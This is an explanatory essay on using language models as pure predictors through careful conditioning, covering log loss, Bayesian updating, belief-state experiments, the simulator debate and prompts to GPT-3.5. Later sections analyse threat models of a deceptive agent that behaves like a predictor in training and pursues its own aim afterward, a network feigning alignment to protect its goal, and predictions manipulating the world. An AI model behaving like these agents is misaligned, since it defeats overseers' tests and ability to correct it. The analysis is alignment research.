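# Using predictive models and simulators safely by careful conditioning

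## Language models as predictors, and what a prompt does to them

Careful conditioning is a proposed way to get useful work from powerful language models at low risk. Developers would keep the model as the text predictor that its first stage of training produces, instead of training it into an agent. Users would then choose prompts whose most likely continuation is useful text by competent, well-meaning people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) sets out the full proposal. Understanding it mostly requires ordinary probability, applied to text.

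### Next-token prediction and log loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities for the next token. To generate text, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

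The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over a huge collection of text, compare its probabilities at each position with the token that came next, and adjust its internal weights to reduce a penalty called log loss. If the model gave probability $q$ to the token that came next, the penalty is $-\log q$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The penalties over a document add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole document, so lowering the loss means giving real documents higher probability.

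Under the logarithmic penalty, a model does best on average by reporting the true probabilities, which is not the case for every penalty. Suppose that after a certain passage the next word is "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" 30% of the time. A model that reports those figures has an average penalty of 0.61. Reporting 90% for rain raises the average to 0.76, reporting 50% raises it to 0.69, and reporting 100% makes the penalty infinite the first time the next word is "snow". If the penalty were instead one minus the probability given to the word that occurred, reporting 70% would give an average of 0.42 and reporting 100% would give only 0.30, so training would push the model to exaggerate.

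Statisticians call a rule "strictly proper" when a forecaster does best on average by reporting her true probabilities and does worse with any others. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reviewed the theory, which owes a good deal to weather forecasting, and the logarithmic score is among their standard examples. The version that matters for language models concerns forecasts that depend on context. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give it as a theorem: under a strictly proper rule, the expected loss reaches its minimum only when the forecast for each context equals the true distribution of outcomes in that context. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) puts the same fact as an equation,

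$$\text{average log loss} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, P_{\text{model}}) + \text{constant},$$

where the first term measures how far the model's distribution lies from that of the data and is zero only when the two coincide. The constant is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove.

This result describes the minimum of the loss, which training only approaches. It also doesn't cover prompts unlike anything in the training data, because no loss was ever measured on them. Hubinger and colleagues write that if all we know about a model is that developers trained it on prediction, it could behave in any way on unfamiliar prompts. How well a real model's probabilities match real frequencies, a property called calibration, has to be measured.

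### Base models, post-trained models and temperature

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. The chatbots most people know have also gone through post-training, in which developers adjust the weights further so that the model answers as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this stage as reinforcing helpful, accurate responses and making inaccurate or harmful ones less likely.

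*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, then on long documents. The team then post-trained it into separate "Think" and "Instruct" models in three steps: imitation of example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. For the larger Olmo model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The two phases overlap in content because the team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later base-model data.

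A prompt alone can make a base model act as a crude assistant, without any change to its weights. If the prompt is a transcript in which an assistant answers a person's questions well, and it ends where the assistant's next turn begins, the most likely continuation is a helpful answer.

Temperature is a setting that developers or users apply when they draw tokens. It divides the scores by a number $T$ before softmax turns them into probabilities, a step that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) works through in detail:

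$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. At $T = 1$ the draw follows the model's own probabilities. At $T = 0.5$ the 70% chance of "rain" rises to about 84%, at $T = 2$ it falls to about 60%, and as $T$ approaches zero the software picks "rain" every time. A fair sample of the model's predictions therefore requires a temperature of 1. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes that the draw at this temperature occasionally lands on one of the vocabulary's many very improbable tokens, and the text can get worse from there. Base models also do poorly at very low temperatures. Hubinger and colleagues found that an early OpenAI base model at temperature zero mostly repeated itself or recited memorised passages.

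### A prompt as evidence

Conditioning a model means fixing some observations and taking the model's predictions given that those observations occurred. A prompt conditions a language model in this way.

Someone has either a fair coin or a biased one that lands heads 90% of the time, and the two are equally likely at the outset. The coin comes up heads three times in a row. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis $h$ after data $D$:

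$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}$$

In words, multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability it gives to the data, then rescale so that the results sum to one.

| Coin | Probability at the start | Chance of three heads | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | about 15% |
| Biased | 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.3645 | about 85% |

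The chance of heads on the next toss is the average of the two coins' chances, weighted by their new probabilities: 0.854 × 0.9 + 0.146 × 0.5, or about 84%. Before any tosses, the same calculation gave 70%. The prediction rose because the three heads made it more probable that the coin is the one with a 90% chance of heads, not because the coin changed.

The answer depends on the starting probabilities as well as the tosses. After the same three heads, an observer who began by thinking every possible bias equally likely would give the next toss an 80% chance of heads.

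Real models do roughly this, but unevenly. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested several small open models and found that all of them leaned towards heads before seeing any flips. When the prompt stated the coin's bias in words, the base models mostly ignored it and still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%. When the prompt listed actual flips, the predictions moved towards the right value, with a clear improvement after only three. The updates resembled Bayes' rule with less weight on older flips, and most of the remaining error came from the initial lean towards heads. This suggests that examples in a prompt can influence a model's predictions more than a description does.

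A later test, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), had less favourable results. It gave seven post-trained models up to a hundred coin flips, one per turn. The models usually updated their predictions in the right direction, but smaller models updated too little and larger ones often became too certain. All seven came from older model families and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the size of these errors is probably a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

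### From coins to authors

The hidden causes of text include who wrote it, when, where and why. A letter that opens "I have the honour to acknowledge yours of the 14th inst." probably comes from a nineteenth-century office, so a good predictor will make steamships more likely in the next paragraph and e-mail much less likely, even though the letter gives no date. Xie and Liang (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, built a small artificial dataset in which each document followed a hidden theme, so predicting the next token well required inferring the theme. Models trained on these documents could also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, by the same inference. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applied the idea to people, arguing that the context narrows down the beliefs, desires and intentions of a hypothetical author,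 and that the continuation is what such an author would write.

A text can carry a surprising amount of evidence about its author. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked post-trained models to identify an author from a single text, without a list of suspects or web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. Success depended on how much of the person's writing the model had probably seen in pretraining, and Claude Opus 5.5 could not name the author of any of 91 stories by unknown writers. The result shows that models can extract evidence about an author from a text, but not how much that evidence affects ordinary prediction, because naming an author on request is a different task from continuing a text in that author's manner.

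These inferences rely on correlations in the training data, and they can be wrong when an author doesn't fit them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models misjudging writers' ages, notes that a formal style and an older author often go together in ordinary text. A predictor that has learned this correlation will tend to mistake a teenager who writes formally for an adult.

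Bayesian inference describes the outputs of an ideal predictor. A trained model may approximate those outputs without containing an explicit table of hypotheses like the one for the coin.

### The camera and the diamond

A predictor always gets its evidence through some channel. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard illustration. It describes a vault that holds a diamond, a camera pointed at the diamond, and a model trained to predict what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and props a photograph of it in front of the lens, the camera still shows a diamond. A perfect predictor of the video would correctly predict that image.

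Hubinger and colleagues applied the camera analogy to language models. Their "camera" is the entire process that turns the world into training data. People write things, some of their writing reaches the internet, and developers collect it, filter it and cut it into tokens. To predict this data well, a model has to represent something of both the world and that process. The model's answers and the prompts people give it are both limited to what could have entered the training data.

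A prompt is an observation conditional, meaning that it conditions the model's predictions on what appears in the data. A user might want to condition on a diamond being in a vault, but can only condition on a picture of a diamond in a vault, which doesn't guarantee that the diamond is there. Similarly, putting "New York Times" at the top of a prompt conditions on a text that carries those words, which could come from the newspaper, a parodist or a forger.

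Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in a quiet town there is a 90% chance that the diamond is in place, a 9% chance that a thief has taken it and left the pedestal visibly empty, and a 1% chance that a thief has replaced it with a photograph. If the camera shows a diamond, only the first and third cases are possible, so the probability that the diamond is really there is 90/91, or about 99%. In a city full of expert burglars, where the three figures are 5%, 75% and 20%, the same picture implies a probability of only 5/25, or 20%. The conclusion to draw from an observation depends on how likely its other possible causes are, which the model estimates from the rest of the prompt and what it learned in training.

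### Observing and intervening

Observing that something happened is different from making it happen. Hubinger and colleagues give the example that if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly in the ground today. Conditioning on a later event therefore changes what a predictor should infer about earlier ones, even though announcing the find would not put treasure in the ground.

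*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from DeepMind, shows how a predictor can go wrong by treating its own actions as if they were an expert's. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model that has learned from records of the expert will correctly predict a prize as soon as it sees which box the expert opens, because the choice reveals where the prize was. When the model makes the choice instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability one half. If it then treats its pick as though the expert had made it, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is still one half. The report's remedy is to count the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about what came before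 them, and to have the model learn only from their effects.

A version of this occurs whenever a language model generates text, because each token it produces goes back into the context as if someone had written it. For example, an imagined fast-food assistant guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own sentence as evidence that they are. If the model is making up an entire document, this is harmless, because drawing tokens one at a time and conditioning on each of them yields a fair sample of whole documents. It becomes a problem when something outside the model, such as a real menu, helps determine what is true.

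A language model treats a prompt as text found in a document. If a user types "the following proof is correct," the model's continuation reflects the kinds of documents in which people write that sentence, including ones with bad proofs. Typing the sentence therefore doesn't ensure that the proof will be correct.

### Prediction and reward

When developers train an agent by reward, rather than training a model to predict, they score what the agent does and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, however the agent earns the score. In Christiano and colleagues' story, an AI operates the vault by searching through possible sequences of actions and carrying out the one whose predicted video looks best to human judges. Swapping the diamond for a fake can look as good as stopping the thief, and a powerful search may well find the swap.

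Conditioning involves no such search. The weights stay fixed, and the prompt selects among continuations to which the model already assigns some probability. Those probabilities come from training with log loss, which rewards the model for matching existing text, not for causing anything to happen. Hubinger and colleagues have to assume that the trained model is this kind of predictor, one that makes each output the best available prediction and does not adjust early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. They also grant that using a predictor to plan actions would probably require access to its representation of the world behind the observations. They ask how much useful work people can safely get from a predictor without that access, by controlling only what it observes.

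## What a trained predictor is predicting: a small experiment and the rival accounts

Hubinger and colleagues assume that a trained model infers the hidden causes of its text and uses them to predict what comes next. This assumption is hard to check in a large model because nobody can list the hidden causes of everything on the internet. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues checked it in a case small enough to work out by hand. They trained a tiny transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, on strings of letters generated by a process they knew exactly.

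### A process with three hidden states

The process, Mess3, is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between states an observer can't see and prints a letter at each step. It has three states and three letters. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 90%, or moves to either of the other two with probability 5% each. It then prints a letter, which in state 1 is A 85% of the time, and B or C 7.5% of the time each. State 2 favours B in the same way, and state 3 favours C.

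An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the letters can do no better than keep a probability for each state and update it by Bayes' rule. At first the three states are equally likely. After an A, the probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 are 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If a B follows, they become about 36%, 59% and 5%. The B is evidence for state 2, but the machine seldom changes state, so state 1 remains a serious possibility.

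Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Plotting the point for every possible string of letters produces a fractal, a figure whose parts repeat the shape of the whole at smaller and smaller sizes. Shai and colleagues therefore predicted that if the network tracks the same probabilities as the ideal observer, the same fractal should appear somewhere in its internal activity.

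The network had four layers, read at most ten letters and represented each position with 64 numbers. The researchers trained it only to predict the next letter, then looked for a linear readout, a formula that gives each of the observer's three probabilities as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers plus a constant. They found one, and it reproduced the fractal. A readout fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals from just any data.

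A second process tested whether the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next bit. The process prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, and starts again. An observer who joins partway through has to work out where in the cycle the process is. There are 36 possible belief states, and many of them imply the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31. Beliefs that imply the same prediction for the next bit can imply different predictions for later ones, so a network that discarded the difference would eventually predict worse.

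This shows that the representation exists, but not how the network updates it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses that question by interpreting attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer, as the means of building the belief geometry. The linear form isn't mathematically necessary, since someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the second process perfectly without it.

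### From letters to language

For real language, a full set of beliefs about hidden states would need far more dimensions than any network has. A network can use fewer by tracking independent processes separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on symbols that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. Tracking every combined state takes 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately takes 10. The trained network used about 10, although nothing in the data marked the symbols as having parts. When the processes were not quite independent, the network still separated them at first, which lost some accuracy, and added dimensions later.

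*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real prose. A small open model wrote ordinary text while a program nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The program kept each direction for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea trained a new network from scratch on 400,000 of these short documents, with no labels for the nudges. A linear readout of the new network identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for chance and 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up. The fit to that observer's probabilities was much looser than in the toy experiment, with an R² of 0.49. A comparison network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random reached 0.41. So most of the fit came from recognising a direction by its effect on recent words, and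 only a little from learning how the directions follow one another.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence about full-sized language models. It tested six open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. Thirty of the processes were new, so they were probably absent from the pretraining data. The models had to infer from the prompt alone both how a process worked and which state it was in. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear readouts of the models' activity recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in a model's activity with a different one, the model's predictions shifted to fit the new belief. Writing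 in a random belief had no such effect.

These scores make the models look somewhat better than they are. For most of the processes, letters with no long-range structure also gave surprisingly high scores. The team chose processes that the models predict well. The overwriting may also have worked mainly through the part of a belief that determines the next letter. The models' final predictions were cruder than their internal activity. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a rule that uses only the last three to five letters.

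Even a perfect result on Mess3 would leave the main question about large models open. There are only 59,049 possible ten-letter inputs, and training drew tens of millions of strings, so the network received very few unfamiliar prompts, whereas a language model receives them constantly. Mess3 also has just one set of hidden causes, while a page of text results from its author, the author's situation, and the process that put the page in a dataset. The experiment can't show which of these a large model represents.

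### Five accounts of a base model

To help tell the possibilities apart, Hubinger and colleagues suggest prompting the model with an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook, changed so that space has seven dimensions. The model might continue with science fiction, ignore the change and carry on with the ordinary textbook, or work out the physics correctly.

The pseudonymous writer janus proposed the simulator account in 2022, with GPT-3 as the main example. The account compares the trained network to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to things that obey those laws. The same physics governs a doctor and a poisoner, but it has neither one's aims. Likewise, the network produces whatever characters the prompt sets up without taking on their aims, and the characters disappear when the scene ends. janus called these characters simulacra, though "persona" is now the more common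 term. Marks, Lindsey and Olah later extended the idea to post-trained assistants. Given the altered textbook, a simulator should continue the scene by its learned rules, so a serious author writing about seven dimensions would keep doing so as competently as the network can manage. janus expected models to cope with many such cases, because language lets people combine familiar pieces into situations nobody has described before.

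In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas makes the narrower claim that models sometimes infer an author from the context, and only partially. How a model continues an unfamiliar prompt then depends on which author it infers. For example, a model needs some idea of what else a person believes to plausibly continue their text giving the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. The altered textbook might suggest a mathematician or a novelist, or the model might not infer any coherent author.

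Hubinger and colleagues think a good predictor has to model more than the author, because what people write depends on what is going on around them. It also has to represent the author's surroundings, in more detail close to the author and more roughly further away. In their account, the model predicts what its "camera" would record, so with the altered textbook it has to infer how such a page got into the data. The page could be a misprint, part of a novel or an advanced exercise, and the model should weigh these by how often each produces pages like this one. The answer also depends on which camera the model has learned. If it is a fixed physical one, such as a set of websites between 2015 and 2022, the model will explain the page by something in the physical world. They also consider a "general inductor", which weighs every computable process that could have produced its data, and whose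 behaviour on strange prompts would be much harder to predict.

A large model could also be a loose collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that each work on some kinds of text. Such a model would probably recite the textbook's usual next paragraph, or mix seven-dimensional wording with three-dimensional formulas. Its failures on unfamiliar prompts would follow no general pattern. Hubinger and colleagues dismiss this account for models with human-level abilities, because they think predicting people that well requires some degree of optimisation. It may be too early to dismiss it for smaller models. Qwen3.5-9B did about as well on the letter sequences as a rule with a very short memory, although similar accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses such a rule.

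The most worrying possibility is an agent with an aim of its own, which predicts text well during training only because this helps it pursue that aim later. It would behave exactly like a predictor on ordinary prompts, but on a prompt showing that training was over, it would choose whatever output best served its aim. The altered textbook would probably not expose it, since writing correct physics wouldn't hinder that aim. Hubinger and colleagues consider such an agent a less likely product of pretraining than of other training, because prediction is a simple goal. They also warn that no behavioural test can rule it out, since the agent could give whatever answers the testers hoped for. Finding belief states inside the network can't rule it out either, because a deceptive agent would also need accurate beliefs about its text.

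### Objections to the word "simulator"

The simulator account drew criticism early on. *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes two critics. Habryka called the core thesis wrong. Turner credited the account with identifying a "huge miss" in earlier speculation, but warned that talk of simulation "can often give a false sense of understanding".

The word "simulation" is misleading partly because it suggests a single world moving forward step by step. According to *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, a prompt corresponds to a distribution over many processes that might have written it. A letter from the trenches, for example, may have been written by a soldier or by a novelist imagining one, so the model's prediction is a mixture of the two until later text shows which is right.

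The same post points out that a system can predict text very well and still be very bad at generating plausible text. Suppose that at every token a model puts 1% of its probability on words that no person would write there, and is otherwise perfect. Its average log loss rises by only 0.01, but a 500-token sample has less than a 1% chance of containing none of these words.

*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* describes a case where the simulator account leads us to expect the wrong behavior. The model was given prompts for film reviews written by characters known for their honesty, but the films didn't exist. A simulated honest person should admit they haven't heard of the film, but the model wrote the reviews anyway. We would expect this from next-token prediction, because a film review heading in the training data is nearly always followed by a review.

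One can defend janus by saying that the text moves forward, with no claim about the world behind it. Sampling one token at a time certainly does move the text forward. But in this reading "simulator" adds little to "predicts the next token from the earlier ones". The distinction between the network and its characters is still useful, because a false statement by a character is weak evidence about what the network could produce with a different prompt.

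### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, rejects "simulator" for a different reason. He argues that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by the two primes. Writing the page is easy because the writer can choose the primes first and then multiply them. A model has to factor the product to predict the first prime, and factoring is far harder than multiplying.

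Less contrived text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists observe their results before writing them down, but a predictor has to foresee them. A writer may spend days on a passage that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing that person very well. An actress could reproduce all of someone's errors without being prone to them herself.

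The loss therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human ability. Yudkowsky goes further and concludes that models probably don't think as people do, and that they are predictors rather than simulators or imitators. Reviewers of the essay objected that his arguments are about the training task, while this conclusion is about the trained model. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar complaint about the word "predictor". It argues that a human is a predictor of the next sensation at the same level that an AI is a next-token predictor, and that neither description shows how the system thinks.

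Training also isn't guaranteed to reach a difficult objective. A model that can't factor large numbers can give each digit of the first prime a probability of about one in ten. This gives a log loss of about 2.3 per digit, and training may never find anything better. Once the first prime is given, the model can find the second by division. A network with limited capacity will usually reduce its loss more by learning the regular features of people's writing than by learning to predict their random slips.

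The actress is probably the part of the argument most useful for careful conditioning. If a network with more than human ability continues an average student's essay, a good prediction is an average essay, mistakes included. A user who wants better work has to supply a prompt that implies a better author.

### Can one predictor serve any aim?

janus also claimed that a model's predictive power places no restriction on the aims of the characters it predicts. One predictor could produce agents that pursue any objective, with any degree of skill up to a ceiling set by the model's own power. janus named this the prediction orthogonality thesis, after the older idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Hubinger and colleagues think it is basically right, and their proposal depends on something like it, since they want to choose whose work the model predicts.

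*Language Models as Agent Models* describes an early, small experiment. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of statements, the second believed another, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labels showing which kind of author wrote each one. After five tokens of a new article, a linear readout of the network identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's internal state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of its output consisted of that author's statements. The network could therefore produce text by an author with consistent beliefs, even though the network as a whole had no consistent set of beliefs.

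Andreas also discusses an experiment in which Lin, Hilton and Evans asked real language models questions whose most popular answers are false. About 38% of the answers were truthful under a neutral prompt. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither the professor prompt nor the conspiracy prompt contained information about the questions, so the difference came from the kind of author each implied.

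These results support a modest version of the thesis, that the same weights can produce writers with opposed aims. They fall well short of showing this for "any objective", because the models are old, the training data contained many authors of these kinds, and giving false answers takes little skill. A stronger test would compare how competently one model pursues a common aim and a very rare one. The thesis is also about what a predictor can produce, while a user needs to know what it will produce after a particular prompt. Skill and aims can be correlated in the training text, so a prompt that specifies only exceptional skill may also change which aims the simulated author is likely to have.

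## The 2023 proposal: asking a predictor for the work of human researchers

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their plan with research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the aims people intend. A user would prompt the model to predict what excellent human researchers would write, then use any good ideas in the text. They picked this task because it includes the difficulties they care about, and they expect the same methods to work for other equally hard tasks.

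Besides a pure predictor, the plan needs a prompt that implies people did the work without AI, because an AI author might be misaligned. Suppose a user gives the model an observation of a researcher starting a project and asks what a camera above her desk will record a year later. To answer well, the model has to predict the year of unobserved work in between. The proposal assumes that future models will handle images and video as well as text, and that developers can add footage from any camera they need to the training data.

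One advantage of predicting researchers instead of employing them is that a prompt can set conditions nobody can arrange in reality. A modest version would predict one researcher who has always slept well and is always in a good mood. The authors think people's best and worst days differ so much that a long run of best days would greatly help in designing experiments or criticising arguments. The predicted researchers also only have to find an answer, and it is up to the people who read the output to carry it out.

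A model may explain an observation in a way the user didn't intend. In the paper's example, a model is given the observation that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. If the model has little information about him, it may infer that he went home to his family. If it has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer another cause, perhaps an earthquake. The same prompt can therefore imply quite different circumstances depending on what the model has learned, which the user can't fully inspect.

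### Two prompts to GPT-3.5

The paper describes a small test of the plan on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had post-trained with human feedback. The test used a temperature of zero, and the paper reports the first attempt with each prompt.

The first prompt was only a heading, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that, unfortunately, no single solution exists, and then gave general advice about defining a system's goals and developing an ethical framework. This is a sensible prediction, since nobody who had used such a heading by then had a solution.

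The second prompt added "ARC Technical Report" before the same words. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, whose report introduced the diamond and the camera. This time the model wrote an introduction saying that the report "presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem" and would set out principles and discuss their implications. The label made the prompt look like the start of a research organisation's report rather than a general article, and such reports usually at least claim to do what their titles describe.

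Neither continuation shows the best the model could do. The first is a prediction of what people write under an ambitious heading, which may be far from the best ideas the model could produce. The second is a prediction of a report that claims success, but it contains no solution to check. Correct and mistaken reports could open with the same paragraph, so we can't tell from it which kind the model was predicting.

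Post-training makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the more cooperative answer might come from training in helpfulness rather than from any inference about ARC. The authors also tried davinci, a base model. It continued the bare heading with a remark that a full solution would require a lot of work, and the ARC label didn't seem to help. An earlier draft of the paper used a future date instead of the label, but the authors removed that example when further tests left them unsure that the effect was real. The ARC example illustrates the idea, but with one sample per prompt it is very weak evidence for it.

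### When the model takes the prompt for something else

A prompt that describes something extraordinary may look like fiction. For example, "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious book or of an April Fools' post. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that would be unlikely if the page were a joke, such as the same page seen on several days, detailed reviews on other sites, news reports, and cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers.

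They also suggest training the model on documents labelled at random points with their true web address and date. A user could then start a new label partway through a continuation and see which source the model predicts. This would show whether a supposed research paper had drifted into parody. The model still treats a label only as an observation, and false labels in training could make it rely less on the others. The authors therefore want developers to commit to training only on genuine labels.

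If the observations are unlikely enough, the best explanation for them may be that someone wrote them to prompt a language model. The model might then continue with more prompt, since that is what a prompt-writer would type next. To disguise the prompt better, developers could train a second model to tell real documents from prompts, and use only the prompts it classifies as real. They could also leave out details that are hard to fake and let the predictor fill them in.

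The authors doubt that disguising prompts will work, because a convincing page from the future might have to include many details that are much easier to check than to produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number. They put more hope in a model that can recognise a prompt and still predict what would follow if the events it describes had occurred. Whether training produces such a model depends on how models generalise, which they say they are quite uncertain about. Even such a model could go wrong if its training data included collections of prompts, so developers might have to remove those collections.

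A similar problem arises when the model treats a text as its own output. The context fills with the model's own tokens as it writes, so a model that can recognise its own style may recognise the text as its own. Once the model is predicting itself, almost any continuation is correct, because whatever it writes is what it would have written. The log loss then doesn't favour a good proof over a page of nonsense. Disguising the text is again unlikely to help, and the authors again hope that the model will treat the text as something found on the internet, wherever it came from.

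Hubinger and colleagues regard these failures as nuisances more than dangers. A model that extends prompts or imitates itself is of little use, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it. That seems right for everyday prompts but is less reassuring for the unusual prompts in this plan, because a company can sell a very good assistant without needing it to predict five years of imaginary research.

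The content of the prompt can cause two smaller problems. First, a video that slightly violates the laws of physics may lead the model to predict an animated film. The proposed remedy is to leave out the video and condition on a second model's output, such as "this image contains a dog", so that the predictor fills in a consistent scene. Second, the predicted people might notice something strange. If a company used a simulated interview with Bill Gates to make all its decisions, the questions might lead the simulated Gates to suspect what was going on, and nobody can say how he would respond. More ordinary questions would make this less likely.

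### Predictions that change the world, and data from a simulation

A published prediction can affect whether it comes true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a trusted model gives a share a 30% chance of falling, its owners stay calm and the chance really is 30%. When the model gives 98%, they rush to sell, and the chance really is 98%. Both forecasts are accurate, but their average log losses are 0.61 and 0.10, so a model that allowed for its own influence and chose the lower loss would predict 98% and cause the crash. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this on a larger scale, because very predictable worlds tend to be bad. Dead people, for example, are easier to predict than living ones. Pretraining neither rewards nor punishes this behaviour, since a model's predictions can't affect old text. One remedy is to ask about a world where a random number has determined that nobody will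 read the prediction. But other AI systems in that world might still predict this one's output and influence people, so Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably has to imply a world without powerful AI. Hudson, one of the five authors, has since worked on a different remedy. *The Case for Predictive Models* (Hudson, 2024) describes it as asking for a separate prediction for each way people might respond.

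The model might also assign a significant probability to its data coming from a simulation. A future AI system could run many simulations of the predictor and arrange strange events in them, and the predictor's forecasts would include those events. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this anthropic capture. Unlikely prompts increase the risk. Suppose the model starts with a one-in-a-million probability of being in a simulation, and the prompt describes an event that has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in the ordinary world but that a simulator would certainly stage. The simulation is now about a thousand times more probable than the ordinary explanation. Better prompts can't solve this, because anything in a prompt could also happen in a simulation, and keeping prompts plausible limits what users can ask for. The paper favors a model with a fixed physical camera, which would ignore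 simulated sources, but says that being confident a model works this way would probably require tools for examining the inside of the network.

### Why prediction might be easier to instil than human values

All of this assumes that pretraining produces a predictor and not a deceptive agent. Hubinger and colleagues argue for this on the grounds that prediction is a simple aim and that training favours simpler solutions among those that reach the same loss. Any network that predicts text very well needs a detailed model of the world, whatever its aim, so the comparison depends on how much extra information each aim requires.

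Suppose developers want an AI system to satisfy human preferences. A network with that aim would have to store those preferences, which are complicated, or at least a way of finding them in its model of the world. A network that aims to make as many paperclips as possible has a much simpler goal to store. It can work out during training that pleasing the developers is the best way to get paperclips later, and it will then behave just as well as the network with the right aim. A training bias towards simplicity therefore favours the paperclip network. This advantage mostly disappears when developers train a network only to predict the next token, because that aim is about as simple as any a deceptive agent could have.

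The order in which a network learns things supports the same conclusion. A network trained on a complicated aim may first acquire a rough substitute for it. If the network then learns that it is in training, it can protect the substitute by pretending to have the intended aim. But a network can acquire a simple aim completely before it learns that it is in training. Next-token prediction also does little to reward a network for learning about its own situation early on, and doesn't directly reward it for caring about anything beyond the current prediction.

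The authors have doubts about their argument, because a predictor needs a rule for what belongs to the data stream it predicts, including in unfamiliar cases. The simplest rule considers every possible source, including simulated ones, which leads back to anthropic capture. A rule that admits only physical sources takes more information to specify. A deceptive agent needs no such rule, because it can work out in each case which output serves its aim, although that aim also takes information to specify. The authors suggest making the data collection procedure as simple as possible. Current practice is far from this, judging by Olmo 3, whose developers trained the base model on several datasets in sequence.

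They also worry about what good prediction requires. People plan years ahead, so a network that predicts them needs some machinery for long-term planning, and further training could lead the network to use that machinery for its own purposes. Information about its own situation also eventually helps the network predict text such as papers about AI. Even an honest predictor might solve a hard problem by searching over possible programs, and then find and run a misaligned one. A predictor has no preference about this, so it wouldn't try to avoid it as a well-aligned agent would. Users also can't check a prediction about imaginary researchers against what happened, so a deceptive model would have more room to mislead them.

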